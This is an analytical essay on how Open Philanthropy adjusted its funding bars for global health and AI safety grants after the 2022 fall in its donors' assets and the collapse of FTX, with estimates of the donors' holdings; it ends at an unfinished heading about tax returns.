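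Ideally, Berger and Favaloro would rank 50 years of possible grants and fund them from the top down until the money ran out. The ranking has to adjust for the year of each grant, because unspent money earns a return. At 7 per cent a year, $1 million becomes about $2 million in ten years. In Open Philanthropy's example, a $2 million grant in 2032 therefore ranks equally with a $1 million grant in 2022 if both do the same total amount of good.

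Open Philanthropy approximated the list with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. Some factors in the model favour spending early. Child mortality and extreme poverty are falling, so the best opportunities will shrink, and new funders may take some of those that remain. Others favour waiting, because invested money grows and research may find better things to fund. Coefficient Giving describes an earlier version of the model, built with GiveWell's help to settle a $100 million allocation.

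The simulation's main result was that each year Open Philanthropy should spend 8 to 10 per cent of its remaining assets meant for charities like GiveWell's. Open Philanthropy should therefore set the bar so that the coming year's grants above it add up to that percentage.

That is faster than level payments over 50 years, which would start at about 7.2 per cent with a 7 per cent return. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy had also concluded from the model that spending should start high and then fall in dollar terms each year, though this might be a flaw in the model. It had also concluded that the bar should fall by about 4 per cent a year, so it expected a gradual decline in ordinary times.

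Under a rule of this kind, when a market fall shrinks a funder's assets, its budget shrinks by the same proportion. A funder with $10 billion set aside would spend $800 million to $1 billion in the next year. If the $10 billion fell to $6 billion, it would spend $480 million to $600 million.

### Why bednets lose more than research

A higher bar cuts some programmes more than others. Berger and Favaloro compared a charity that hands out bednets with one that researches new malaria treatments. An extra $10 million for bednets does nearly as much good as the $10 million before it, because the charity can expand to a place with only slightly less malaria. The research charity may not find enough qualified scientists to hire, so its second $10 million does much less good. The table applies their figures to a rise in the bar from 950x to 1050x, the example used in one of their charts.

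| | First $10m | Next $10m | Funded at 950x | Funded at 1050x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1100x | 1000x | $20m | $10m |
| Malaria research | 2000x | 500x | $10m | $10m |

The bednet charity loses half its money, but the research charity loses none because its funder was never going to pay for the second $10 million, which would have been the worst use of money in the table.

Open Philanthropy uses a number called eta (η) to measure how quickly returns diminish. The good done by the last dollar is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. For GiveWell's charities it used an η of 0.375, so doubling their funding lowers the value of the last dollar by 23 per cent. For research and advocacy it assumed something closer to logarithmic returns, where η is 1 and doubling the funding halves the value of the last dollar.

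The same formula gives the cut in spending that a higher bar requires, because spending is proportional to the bar raised to the power −1/η:

| Rise in the bar | Cut with η = 0.375 (GiveWell's charities) | Cut with η = 1 (research and advocacy) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 9% |
| 20% | 39% | 17% |
| 100% | 84% | 50% |

These cuts apply to a programme's funding from all donors together. If the other donors keep giving, Open Philanthropy's own contribution has to shrink by more. Berger and Oehlsen made a related point in October 2023. GiveWell has many other donors, who will pay for most of its best opportunities anyway, so Open Philanthropy's money mainly affects whether the weaker ones go ahead. Farm animal welfare has few other donors, and some of the best grants there would not happen without Open Philanthropy.

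### The decision

If Open Philanthropy had cut its tentative $500 million for GiveWell's charities in proportion to the fall in its assets, the charities would have received $300 million, and by the reasoning above they should have received even less. They received $350 million because GiveWell was finding more to fund than Open Philanthropy had expected. Open Philanthropy had forecast about $430 million of opportunities in 2022 that were at least eight times as good as giving cash to very poor people, but GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million.

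The smaller assets and the better opportunities both raised the bar, but they had opposite effects on GiveWell's allocation. Accounting for both, Berger and Favaloro arrived at a bar of 1100x to 1200x, or about $83 to $91 per healthy year of life. That was consistent with giving GiveWell's charities $250 million to $450 million. They chose the middle, $350 million, which was 30 per cent below the tentative plan and $50 million above the 2021 allocation.

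Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy decided in July how much they would give, before they knew how much other people would give. If a large funder waits and then fills whatever gap remains, every dollar from a smaller donor saves the large funder a dollar, so the smaller donor has less reason to give.

Getting the amount exactly right mattered little for Open Philanthropy's own results. It estimated that giving $100 million too much or too little would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million. Near the best allocation, the last dollar does almost the same good wherever it goes, so moving money between uses loses little value. The loss is roughly the misplaced sum times half the difference in value per dollar between the two uses, so a loss of $5 million on $100 million implies a difference of about 10 per cent.

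Open Philanthropy did not publish how much money it had in mind for charities like GiveWell's, but the allocation allows a rough estimate. If $350 million was 8 to 10 per cent of the total, the total was between $3.5 billion and $4.4 billion. The range could easily be wider, since an allocation of $250 million or $450 million would also have fitted the model.

In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) had called the $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023 tentative, and said it could rise or fall with a material change in assets, the bar for grants or other opportunities. Even after the cut, Open Philanthropy expected to spend more on global health and wellbeing in 2022 than in any previous year, both in dollars and as a share of assets.

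### The shock at GiveWell

GiveWell aimed to find and fund about $1 billion of highly cost-effective programmes a year by 2025, and had increased its staff from 39 to 53 in the year to February 2022. The market downturn then lowered its fundraising forecast. GiveWell's *Organizational Updates* (2022), a June paper for its board, reports that at the start of the year GiveWell expected to raise $700 million to $800 million in 2022, but by June it expected $500 million to $600 million.

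Open Philanthropy's smaller commitment accounts for $150 million of the drop, or about three-quarters of the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges. Most of the rest is because GiveWell now expected gifts from its other donors to stay flat or fall. Some of those donors held technology stocks and cryptocurrencies, and GiveWell told its board that the year's total would depend partly on the prices of these assets. Having many other donors protected GiveWell less because some of them lost money at the same time as Moskovitz and Tuna.

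In July 2022 GiveWell reported that it might find $750 million of grants at least six times as cost-effective as cash transfers, $150 million to $250 million more than it expected to raise. Six months earlier, it had expected to have about $110 million left at the end of the year because it could not find enough good grants. It now planned to raise its bar from six times cash to ten times and to pause investigations of programmes that clearly fell short.

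GiveWell's new bar of ten times cash is about 1300x on Open Philanthropy's scale, a little above Open Philanthropy's new bar. But GiveWell's bar rose by two-thirds, and Open Philanthropy's by a fifth at most. One reason is that GiveWell had been trying to match each year's grants to that year's donations, so a fall in donations reduced that year's grants by the full amount, whereas Open Philanthropy could spread its loss over 50 years. GiveWell's bar had also been unusually low, because GiveWell had expected more money than it could use.

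In a footnote to the July post, Berger wrote that he felt some responsibility for GiveWell's shortage. Open Philanthropy had announced the tentative $500 million in November 2021, around the time GiveWell said it would carry money over into the next year. Berger thought the two announcements had led some donors to hold off on giving. He still believed it was right to share the projection with GiveWell, which needed it for planning, but thought Open Philanthropy should have stressed much more that the plan could change.

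*Assorted updates*, a later GiveWell board paper, supports him on the direction of the effect but not on its size. It confirms that some donors held back or gave less, but most of those GiveWell spoke to understood the decision and were not worried. GiveWell could not tell how much it had lost. Its fundraising in 2021 was very strong, even excluding Open Philanthropy's money and a $50 million gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Some donors also said they were giving more in 2022 because of the shortage.

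Berger tried to bring other donors back. He wrote that GiveWell's marginal recommendation would probably do about 20 per cent more good than in the previous year. He also planned to give half of a donor-advised fund to GiveWell's recommendations. He and his wife had been saving the fund for an exceptional opportunity.

GiveWell raised $603 million in its 2022 reporting year, which ran to January 2023. That was just above the reduced forecast and slightly more than in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave 58 per cent of it. Gifts from everyone else fell by 10 per cent, to $257 million. That drop was smaller than Buterin's single gift the year before, so it is weak evidence that ordinary donors had pulled back.

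GiveWell directed $425 million to charities, down from $518 million in 2021, even though Open Philanthropy's contribution had risen by $50 million. GiveWell held back about $128 million of Open Philanthropy's commitment because it expected less from Open Philanthropy in later years and wanted to avoid a sudden drop.

### The bar doubles in 2023

GiveWell was right to be cautious. Berger and Oehlsen took over the global health and wellbeing portfolio in July 2023, and that October they wrote that they had "recently" raised its bar to slightly over 2000x. They cut GiveWell's allocation to an average of $100 million a year.

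Open Philanthropy probably set the new bar between May and early October 2023, but it did not give an exact date. In his review of 2022, published on 10 May 2023, Berger mentioned the mid-2022 adjustment but no later one. He also said Open Philanthropy was still reviewing how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. That review helped determine the new bar. In his next annual review, Berger recalled that in March 2023 Open Philanthropy had put off hiring for work on lead poisoning until the allocation review was over, and that the work got its own budget six months later. This suggests the main decisions came around September.

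A grant can reach 2000x by buying a healthy year of life for about $50, or by raising four people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year with each dollar. On the logarithmic scale, a 1 per cent rise is worth the same to everyone. For a person earning $50,000 that is $500, so four such rises are worth $2,000.

Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons for the increase:

- Available assets were about a third lower than at the end of 2021, which made Open Philanthropy more conservative.
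- They now planned to spend less on global health and wellbeing than they had expected, about as much as in 2021. The fall in assets had prompted them to reconsider the split between portfolios, as had events in the world and the growing number of good grants against catastrophic risks.
- New programmes, such as those on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, had found more grants with high expected returns. When a fixed budget has better grants to choose from, the last one it can afford is better too.

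GiveWell (2023) gave its donors a similar explanation and added that Open Philanthropy had not changed its opinion of GiveWell's recommendations.

The new bar did not apply to every grant. About 75 per cent of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its own global health and wellbeing programmes in 2024 was already promised to programme officers, who had wide discretion within their budgets. Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below 2000x even in their own judgment. In the near term, the bar would matter most in decisions about launching new programmes. GiveWell's allocation was much easier to change than a programme officer's budget. That is a practical reason for making so much of the adjustment there, in addition to the theoretical one about bednets.

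The 2000x bar remained in use. Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes staff using rough models to judge whether a proposed grant is likely to clear it.

### How closely the bar followed the assets

If the bar depended only on assets, its two increases would show how strongly it reacts to a loss. Suppose that the good done by the last dollar varies as assets to the power −e. Then e is the logarithm of the rise in the bar divided by the logarithm of the fall in assets, both expressed as ratios. In July 2022 assets were at 0.6 of their earlier level and the bar was at 1.1 to 1.2 times its old level:

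ln 1.1 ÷ ln (1/0.6) ≈ 0.2, and ln 1.2 ÷ ln (1/0.6) ≈ 0.4

By December 2022, assets had fallen by almost half. Rounding the fall to 50 per cent and comparing it with the doubling of the bar gives e = ln 2 ÷ ln 2 = 1.

The two results happen to match Open Philanthropy's own assumptions. The range of 0.2 to 0.4 for e includes the 0.375 it used for GiveWell's charities, and an e of 1 is the logarithmic case it assumed for research and advocacy. This match doesn't show that Open Philanthropy first treated its portfolio as if it consisted of bednets and later as if it consisted of research.

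The dates do not support that. When Open Philanthropy announced the doubled bar, its assets had partly recovered and were down by a third, not by half. A doubled bar after a fall of a third gives an e of about 1.7, steeper than either assumption. Between July 2022 and October 2023, the assets rose from about 60 to about 67 per cent of their end-2021 value, and the bar rose from around 1150x to over 2000x. If only assets had influenced the bar, it would have fallen slightly.

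Even under logarithmic returns, losing a third of the assets would have raised the bar only from 1000x to 1500x. With the GiveWell value of 0.375, it would have reached about 1160x. Something else must explain the rest of the increase, and the obvious candidates are the smaller share for global health and the new programmes' better grants. Under logarithmic returns, cutting the portfolio's planned share of the assets by a quarter would raise the bar from 1500x to 2000x. The fall in assets may also have contributed to the smaller share, since it was one of the reasons for reviewing the split.

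Only part of the 10 to 20 per cent rise in the bar in July 2022 was due to assets, because GiveWell's unexpected finds also raised it. Money from other donors softened the effect of the fall in assets. Open Philanthropy's $500 million would have been about 65 per cent of the $766 million that GiveWell forecast in February. If that contribution had shrunk by 40 per cent and the rest had held steady, GiveWell's total would have fallen by 26 per cent. With an η of 0.375, the bar would then have risen by about 12 per cent.

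The bars were rough numbers. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that its 1000x bar was within a factor of two of the right figure, and the increase to 2000x was a change of the same size. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Berger and Oehlsen why they had settled on slightly over 2000x and not 1800x or 2200x, and whether they had an analysis they could share. Nobody seems to have answered.

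## November 2022 to January 2023: the pause and the higher bar for AI safety grants

On 10 November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and the communities that work on them. Meta's shares had hit their low of $89 about a week earlier, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose Future Fund paid for much of the same work, was collapsing. When the pause ended, Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for grants, which only about 55 per cent of its recent longtermist spending would have met. The loss of FTX's funding and the donors' own losses both raised the bar, and they happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

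### The loss of the other large funder

The FTX Future Fund, which lasted less than nine months, launched in February 2022 with plans to give at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update. About $20 million of this was for AI, $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These three areas, which closely matched Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, received 64 per cent of the total.

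For a few months, the Future Fund committed money to longtermist causes faster than Open Philanthropy did. In January 2023, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants in Open Philanthropy's database since July 2021, worth about $235 million. That is about $157 million a year, or roughly $50 million in the time the Future Fund took to commit $84 million. The Future Fund probably slowed down after that. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (Sempere, 2022) cites a Forbes figure of $160 million for everything the FTX Foundation had given by September 2022.

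In November, FTX's customers withdrew $6 billion in 72 hours, and Binance, a rival exchange, backed out of a rescue. FTX filed for bankruptcy on the 11th (John and Lang, 2022, *Crypto exchange FTX files for bankruptcy as wunderkind CEO exits*). The Future Fund's staff had already resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*).

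### What the pause covered

Karnofsky announced Open Philanthropy's pause a few hours before the Future Fund team announced its resignation. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) gave four reasons for a higher bar for grants. If FTX's money disappeared, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose from and have to fund a smaller percentage of them. Its own capital had fallen with the market, particularly Meta's stock. The longtermist community was growing and Open Philanthropy's spending was rising, and he expected both trends to continue.

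None of the money Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX. The organization paused because it did not yet know where to set the new bar. Until then, its longtermist grantmakers had only general guidance on which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject, without a numerical bar like the 1000x used in global health.

The pause applied to new commitments, with several exceptions:

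- Urgent grants could go ahead if they seemed very likely to clear the new bar, especially if they were small.
- Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments.
- Core grantees could still get money they needed to avoid a costly disruption.

Global health and wellbeing grants continued as before. Longtermist applicants could still apply, but staff would not evaluate most new applications until the pause ended. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month, and he expected to fund many of the waiting applicants within three months.

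Some large AI safety grants are dated November 2022, including $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy may have decided on them before the 10th, or they may have qualified as exceptions.

On 16 November Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Staff planned to judge these projects by the same standard as any other, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. Other large donors could help fund the effort or ask to see particular applications, but Open Philanthropy told them that their contributions would in effect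 replace its own money.

The emergency applications took up scarce staff time. Ajeya Cotra had only just begun making grants when FTX collapsed, and she soon worked full-time on what she called bailout grants. She recalled in *New roles on my team* (Cotra 2023) that she returned to a more normal programme in late January. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety research in 2022. So for more than two months a main grantmaker in that field was busy with another funder's grantees, and some new AI safety projects would probably have waited even if money had been plentiful.

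The pause lasted about seven weeks and ended around New Year. Karnofsky did not announce this publicly until 30 January, so applicants who relied on his posts waited nearly twelve weeks to learn that it had ended.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy set the new bar. The leader of each grantmaking team ranked nearly all the grants the team had made in the previous 18 months. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. The combined ranking also included some grants by funders associated with FTX.

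To compare two grants, the rankers asked which they would make if they could make only one, relying on rough estimates of impact and on intuition. They sometimes divided a grant into parts and ranked each separately, to allow for diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy could then use the finished list to see which grants any given total budget for the period would have covered.

Karnofsky and his colleagues then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and looked at how much they would spend if they stopped at different tiers. They decided to fund everything at least as good as the grants in tier 4. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions. For example, a grant should not take too long to investigate, and staff should avoid implying that support would last for years, since the bar might rise again.

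About 40 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70 per cent for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55 per cent would have passed the new bar. A new project now had to be roughly as good as the middle of the old portfolio.

These percentages are for the whole longtermist portfolio, which included biosecurity and community building. Open Philanthropy gave no separate figure for AI safety, so AI grants may have done better or worse than the rest.

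The figures are also weighted by dollars, so a few large grants could change them a lot. The ten largest grants in Belfield's list make up more than half of the money. One of these, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University policy centre that works on AI, is a sixth of the total. Moving that grant from one side of the bar to the other would change the share of money above the bar by 17 percentage points.

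Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, even though the new bar excluded 45 per cent of past spending. The 55 per cent above the bar comes to about $86 million of Belfield's total of $157 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to find another $71 million a year of grants above the bar to keep spending level. Karnofsky thought there were now enough good projects without other funding to make up the difference. The money would go to a different set of projects, which Open Philanthropy judged to be better.

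Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said it relied heavily on intuition. Ideally he would have estimated how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, and compared that figure with the figure for the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had seen several attempts at such estimates, but none had persuaded him to depart from his more informal judgement. When the writer Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky had no good answer. Because the exercise ranked grants without measuring how much better one was than another, the rise can't be compared directly with the 10 to 20 per cent increase in the global health bar in July 2022, or with that bar's later doubling.

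### The 20-year and 50-year tests

To choose a budget, Open Philanthropy worked out how much it could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky assumed a 5 per cent annual return after inflation. With that return, spending about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending about 5.5 per cent would exhaust it in about 50.

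Both figures follow from the standard formula for a loan or an annuity. If the return is r and the money must last n years, the yearly payment as a share of the initial capital is

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A fund that earns 5 per cent a year will last 20 years if it pays out 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.377), or 8.0 per cent, of its starting value each year. To last 50 years, it can pay out 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.087), or 5.5 per cent. A $1 billion fund that pays out $80 million at the end of each year earns $50 million in the first year, so its capital shrinks by $30 million. It then earns less each year, so the capital shrinks faster until the money is gone. With payments of $55 million, the fund loses only about $5 million in the first year, so it lasts much longer.

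The payments stay the same in real terms from year to year. For charities like those GiveWell recommends, Open Philanthropy instead planned to spend a percentage of whatever money remained.

Under the new bar, longtermist spending was roughly half the 20-year pace. That put it at about 4 per cent of the capital a year, less than the 5 per cent return that Karnofsky assumed. The table uses 100 for the capital after the 2022 losses and, by assumption, 200 for the capital a year earlier.

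| | Before the losses | After the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist capital | 200 | 100 |
| Yearly spending that would exhaust it in 20 years | 16 | 8 |
| Yearly spending under the new bar | 4 | 4 |
| That spending as a share of capital | 2% | 4% |

Before the losses, spending at this level could have quadrupled before reaching the 20-year pace, and afterwards it could still double. The donors had given so slowly for so long that they had not planned to spend the lost half of their assets for many years. Open Philanthropy reported that total grants still rose, from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022. Sempere plotted Moskovitz's estimated wealth against Open Philanthropy's yearly grants over a longer period and saw little correlation.

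The table is also based on a constant longtermist share of the assets, but that share might have risen. The longtermist portfolio had received about 30 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants through 2022, and Karnofsky planned for it to receive 30 to 50 per cent of future funding. If total assets fell from 100 to 50 while the longtermist share rose from 30 to 50 per cent, longtermist capital would fall only from 30 to 25, while capital for global health and wellbeing would fall from 70 to 25. In 2023 Open Philanthropy did reduce its spending plans for global health and wellbeing and double its bar for grants in that portfolio.

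Outsiders can also use the test to roughly estimate the total. If spending stayed at $157 million a year and that was 4 per cent of longtermist capital, the capital was about $3.9 billion. If that capital was 30 to 50 per cent of all available assets, the total was between $8 billion and $13 billion. This is broadly consistent with a forecast that William Kiely quoted in the comments on Karnofsky's November post, which estimated that Open Philanthropy had $3 billion to $6 billion and the couple had another $6 billion to $10 billion. Moskovitz tweeted that month that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth looked about right but missed about $3 billion in foundation assets.

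### How much was FTX and how much was Meta

The timing suggests that FTX's collapse was the immediate cause. Most of the fall in assets came before Open Philanthropy raised its bar for global health in July, but it announced no similar change for AI safety until FTX collapsed. In January Karnofsky attributed the higher bar to the decline in other funding and the growth of the field. He did not mention the fall in assets in that sentence, though he had quoted his November remarks about Meta earlier in the post.

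A shortage of good projects also helps explain why the fall in assets had little effect at first. Open Philanthropy wrote in May 2023 that the number and size of good grants, more than money, had historically limited its longtermist spending. A funder in that position can lose a lot of capital without rejecting good projects. That limit disappeared when FTX's exit left many projects in need of a funder at once.

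The losses still reduced how much of FTX's funding Open Philanthropy could replace. If its assets had not halved, it could have spent twice as much under the same test, or an extra $157 million a year on Belfield's figures. That is more than the $100 million minimum the Future Fund had planned to give in 2022. The bar would then have risen less, if staff could have evaluated the extra grants. Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy could handle even another $100 million a year.

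FTX's collapse probably explains why the bar rose in November, and the fall in assets helps explain why it rose so much. The growth of the field would eventually have raised it anyway. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much each factor contributed, and with an ordinal ranking it had no obvious way to calculate this.

### The case for spending more

Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should respond to the shortfall by spending more. In a comment on Karnofsky's November post, Jakob said that Open Philanthropy had long complained of too few projects ready for large grants, and that there were now plenty, already staffed, under way and vetted by people it trusted. Jakob argued that a grant to keep such a project running until it found another funder might be unusually good value, and worried that future founders would take fewer risks if they saw the community abandon projects in a downturn.

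James Ozden replied that FTX had judged those projects when money was abundant, so some had probably met a lower bar than Open Philanthropy's. They might never find another funder, because technology stocks were down and a recession seemed likely. In that case, a bridging grant would only delay the projects' end by a year or more. He preferred exit grants of about three months, which would give people time to find other work.

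The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one funder gives $150 million a year, another gives $100 million, and together they pay for the best $250 million of projects. If the second funder disappears and the first raises its budget to $200 million, the first is spending a third more, but the worst $50 million of projects still lose their funding. The bar has to rise unless the remaining funder replaces the whole loss. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, also thought Jakob was right about the new opportunities and Ozden about the bar.

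They disagreed mainly about future funding. A commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that if effective altruism kept attracting billionaires, Open Philanthropy could keep spending at the 2022 rate and let later donors replace the money. Jakob agreed that a funder who expects its bar to fall later should lower it now, since otherwise it would reject better projects today than some it will accept in a few years. But an unexpected loss should still raise the bar, because the funder has less money than it thought.

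Karnofsky's policy was to keep the room to double spending for later, on the assumption that good opportunities would grow faster than capital for the next few years. That would have been a mistake if the best time to spend on AI safety had already come. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea raised this concern in the comments on Karnofsky's January post, asking why not spend the AI money over five to ten years if transformative AI might arrive soon. With a 5 per cent return, that would mean paying out about 13 to 23 per cent of the initial capital each year, three to six times the actual pace.

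Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even a funder who expected transformative AI in well under 20 years might want to hold money back. He argued that funders would have a clearer idea of what to fund once such systems were close, and that even a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a longer wait was some reason to keep a reserve. He had also looked at the ranking again and did not think the grants below the bar were good enough to justify faster spending. This last argument mattered most in practice, but outsiders could not check it without seeing the ranking.

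### The unpublished tiers

Several readers asked to see the list of tiers. One commenter, weeatquince, wanted Open Philanthropy to publish it in full, arguing that global health funders were much more open about which programmes met their funding bars. Publishing the list would help people starting new organisations see what Open Philanthropy was likely to support, let other donors fund good projects it had missed, and let critics point out mistakes.

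Others thought a public list would do more harm than good. Aleks_K expected readers to treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, although Open Philanthropy had ranked particular grants, partly on private information. A commenter called Jason noted that Open Philanthropy had made the list quickly to find a cut-off, so it might have placed many grants a tier too high or too low. Belfield estimated that staff would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees for permission, and thought many would want to dispute their ranking. He suggested releasing the list of grants without the tiers.

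Representatives of Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and a few other groups offered to have their tiers published, even bad ones. Linch, another commenter, joked about agreeing only if the tier was pretty good. Groups with the worst results would indeed have had the most reason to stay off a voluntary list.

A more modest proposal was for Open Philanthropy to tell each grantee its tier privately. This would have avoided most of the objections and helped organisations plan, but according to Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees where they stood. Karnofsky answered several other questions in the thread that March but did not address the request to publish. He said that he expected Open Philanthropy to end support for more projects than usual, and that it would generally try to give them time to plan.

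## 2023 to early 2024: how much came back, and what the figures imply about the holdings

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022. By March 2024 they had regained about half of that loss, and Berger put them about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021. He attributed much of this movement, "but by no means all", to Meta's share price. He also wrote that Moskovitz had continued to diversify gradually out of Meta, so the donors were less exposed to it.

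Meta's shares had recovered all of their 2022 loss by the end of 2023. The donors' recovery was smaller, which is a clue to what they owned, though several quite different portfolios could explain the difference.

### Why Meta recovered and Asana did not

| | End of 2021 | June 2022 | End of 2022 | September 2023 | End of 2023 | Late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $336 | $161 | $120 | $300 | $354 | $494 |
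| Asana | $75 | $18 | $14 | $18 | $19 | $15 |
| S&P 500 | 4,766 | 3,785 | 3,840 | 4,288 | 4,770 | 5,248 |

Meta's stock almost tripled in 2023. Investors had worried in 2022 about its falling revenue and rising costs, but both trends reversed. The company announced about 21,000 job cuts in two rounds, in November 2022 and March 2023, and lowered its spending plans. Advertising sales picked up, so revenue grew 16 per cent in 2023 and profit grew 69 per cent, to $39 billion. Enthusiasm for AI also lifted most large technology stocks that year.

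Asana had no profits to restore, and its revenue growth slowed from 45 per cent in the year to January 2023 to 19 per cent in the following year, when it still lost $257 million. Investors in 2021 had expected years of very fast growth, and they had little reason to pay as much for a company growing at 19 per cent. The shares rose 38 per cent in 2023 but ended the year 87 per cent below their 2021 peak.

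### Testing some simple portfolios

The invented portfolios below serve only to check which kinds of holdings could have produced the published figures. Each starts at 100 at the end of 2021. "Index" means a fund that follows the S&P 500, ignoring dividends.

With 60 in Meta, 40 in the index and no sales, the total would have been 54 after one year and 103 after two. With 40 in Meta, 20 in Asana and 40 in the index, it would have been 50 after one year and 87 after two.

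The donors' assets also had to pay for grants. Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in 2022, according to Berger, and more than $750 million in 2023. Its longtermist spending rate implied that total assets were roughly $8 billion to $13 billion after the losses and about twice that before. If the total was $20 billion at the end of 2021, grants took 3.25% of that amount in 2022 and 3.75% in 2023.

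The next table subtracts those grants from the index holdings at the end of each year. It also includes a version of the 60/40 portfolio in which the owner moves half the Meta shares into the index at the end of 2022 and pays no tax on the sale.

| | June 2022 | End of 2022 | September 2023 | End of 2023 | Late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Meta, 40 index | 61 | 50 | 86 | 95 | 124 |
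| 40 Meta, 20 Asana, 40 index | 56 | 47 | 73 | 79 | 98 |
| 60 Meta, 40 index, half of Meta sold | 61 | 50 | 71 | 77 | 94 |
| **Open Philanthropy's figures** | **about 60** | **50 to 55** | **about 67** | **about 75?** | **or about 75?** |

The September 2023 figure comes from the October announcement of the 2000x bar, which put assets about a third below their level at the end of 2021. The last figure appears twice because Berger gave no valuation date.

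All three portfolios come fairly close to the reported fall in 2022, so the fall alone is weak evidence of the mix. The rebound is better evidence, because an owner who kept all the Meta shares in the 60/40 portfolio would have had 95 at the end of 2023, 20 points more than Open Philanthropy reported.

### What could explain the smaller rebound

Selling Meta before the rebound would explain most of the difference. In the example, selling half the shares at the end of 2022 lowers the final figure from 95 to 77. Berger confirmed that Moskovitz was selling over this period, but did not say how much he sold or at what prices.

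Asana's stock lost most of its value in 2022 and stayed low, which could explain much of the shortfall even if no shares were sold. Moskovitz had at least 76.6 million Asana shares at the end of 2021, worth about $5.7 billion, which would be 29 per cent of a $20 billion total. But Open Philanthropy has not said whether available assets include his Asana stock, or whether it counts the shares at their full market price, which a controlling shareholder would have trouble getting for half a company.

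Private investments are a less obvious explanation. Their owners revalue them only occasionally, so they often seem to fall later and less than public stocks. Late write-downs in 2023 would have held back the recovery. But if the 40 outside Meta had kept its full value in 2022, the 60/40 portfolio would have stood at 61 before grants at the end of that year, well above the 50 to 55 that Open Philanthropy reported. Private assets can therefore help explain the rebound, but they make the 2022 fall harder to explain unless the couple also had more in Meta or Asana than the example assumes.

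The valuation date matters because Meta rose another 40 per cent in the first three months of 2024. If Berger was using prices from late March, all three portfolios are at least 19 points too high. Year-end prices seem more likely. Open Philanthropy's figures of "about a third" below in October and "about 25 per cent" below in March imply that assets rose by roughly 12 per cent. The S&P 500 gained 11 per cent from the end of September to the end of December, and 22 per cent by late March. But both of Open Philanthropy's figures are rounded, so the later date remains possible.

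### Why the weights stay unknown

Suppose the couple sold nothing, held only Meta, Asana and an index fund, and had exactly 50 at the end of 2022 and 75 a year later. After allowing for grants, the only mix that fits is 26 per cent in Meta, 25 per cent in Asana and 49 per cent in the index fund.

Small changes in the assumptions change that answer a lot. If the assets were at 55 at the end of 2022, which "almost half" would also allow, Meta's share drops to 16 per cent. If they were at 50 but the 75 is a late-March figure, Meta's share is 13 per cent and Asana's is 35 per cent. If Moskovitz sold half his Meta shares at the stock's low, a starting share of 60 per cent for Meta fits about as well as any of these. Two or three rounded totals are not enough to determine both the sizes of several holdings and the dates and amounts of sales.

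The estimates that assume no sales also fit poorly with Berger's account. With 26 per cent of the portfolio in Meta and 25 per cent in Asana, Asana would have caused more of the 2022 loss than Meta, yet Berger named only Meta. With 40 per cent in Meta and 20 per cent in Asana, Meta accounts for just over half of the loss, which is closer to Berger's "much" but "by no means all".

A narrower calculation gives a better idea of the couple's exposure in 2023. Going from 50 to 75 is a gain of 50 per cent, or 57.5 per cent before that year's grants. Meta gained 194 per cent. If everything else the couple owned rose 24 per cent, like the S&P 500, Meta could have made up only about 20 per cent of their assets at the start of the year:

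(57.5 − 24) ÷ (194 − 24) ≈ 0.20

If the couple's other assets matched the Nasdaq's 43 per cent gain in 2023, Meta made up about 10 per cent of their assets at the start of that year. If the other assets gained only 8 per cent, Meta's share was about 27 per cent. Both estimates assume that nobody sold Meta stock during 2023, so the January share could have been higher if large sales came early in the year. In the unsold 60/40 portfolio, it would have been 43 per cent. Meta's share of the couple's assets was therefore probably well under half at the start of 2023, which supports Karnofsky's caution that people overestimated it.

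### What the foundation's tax returns show

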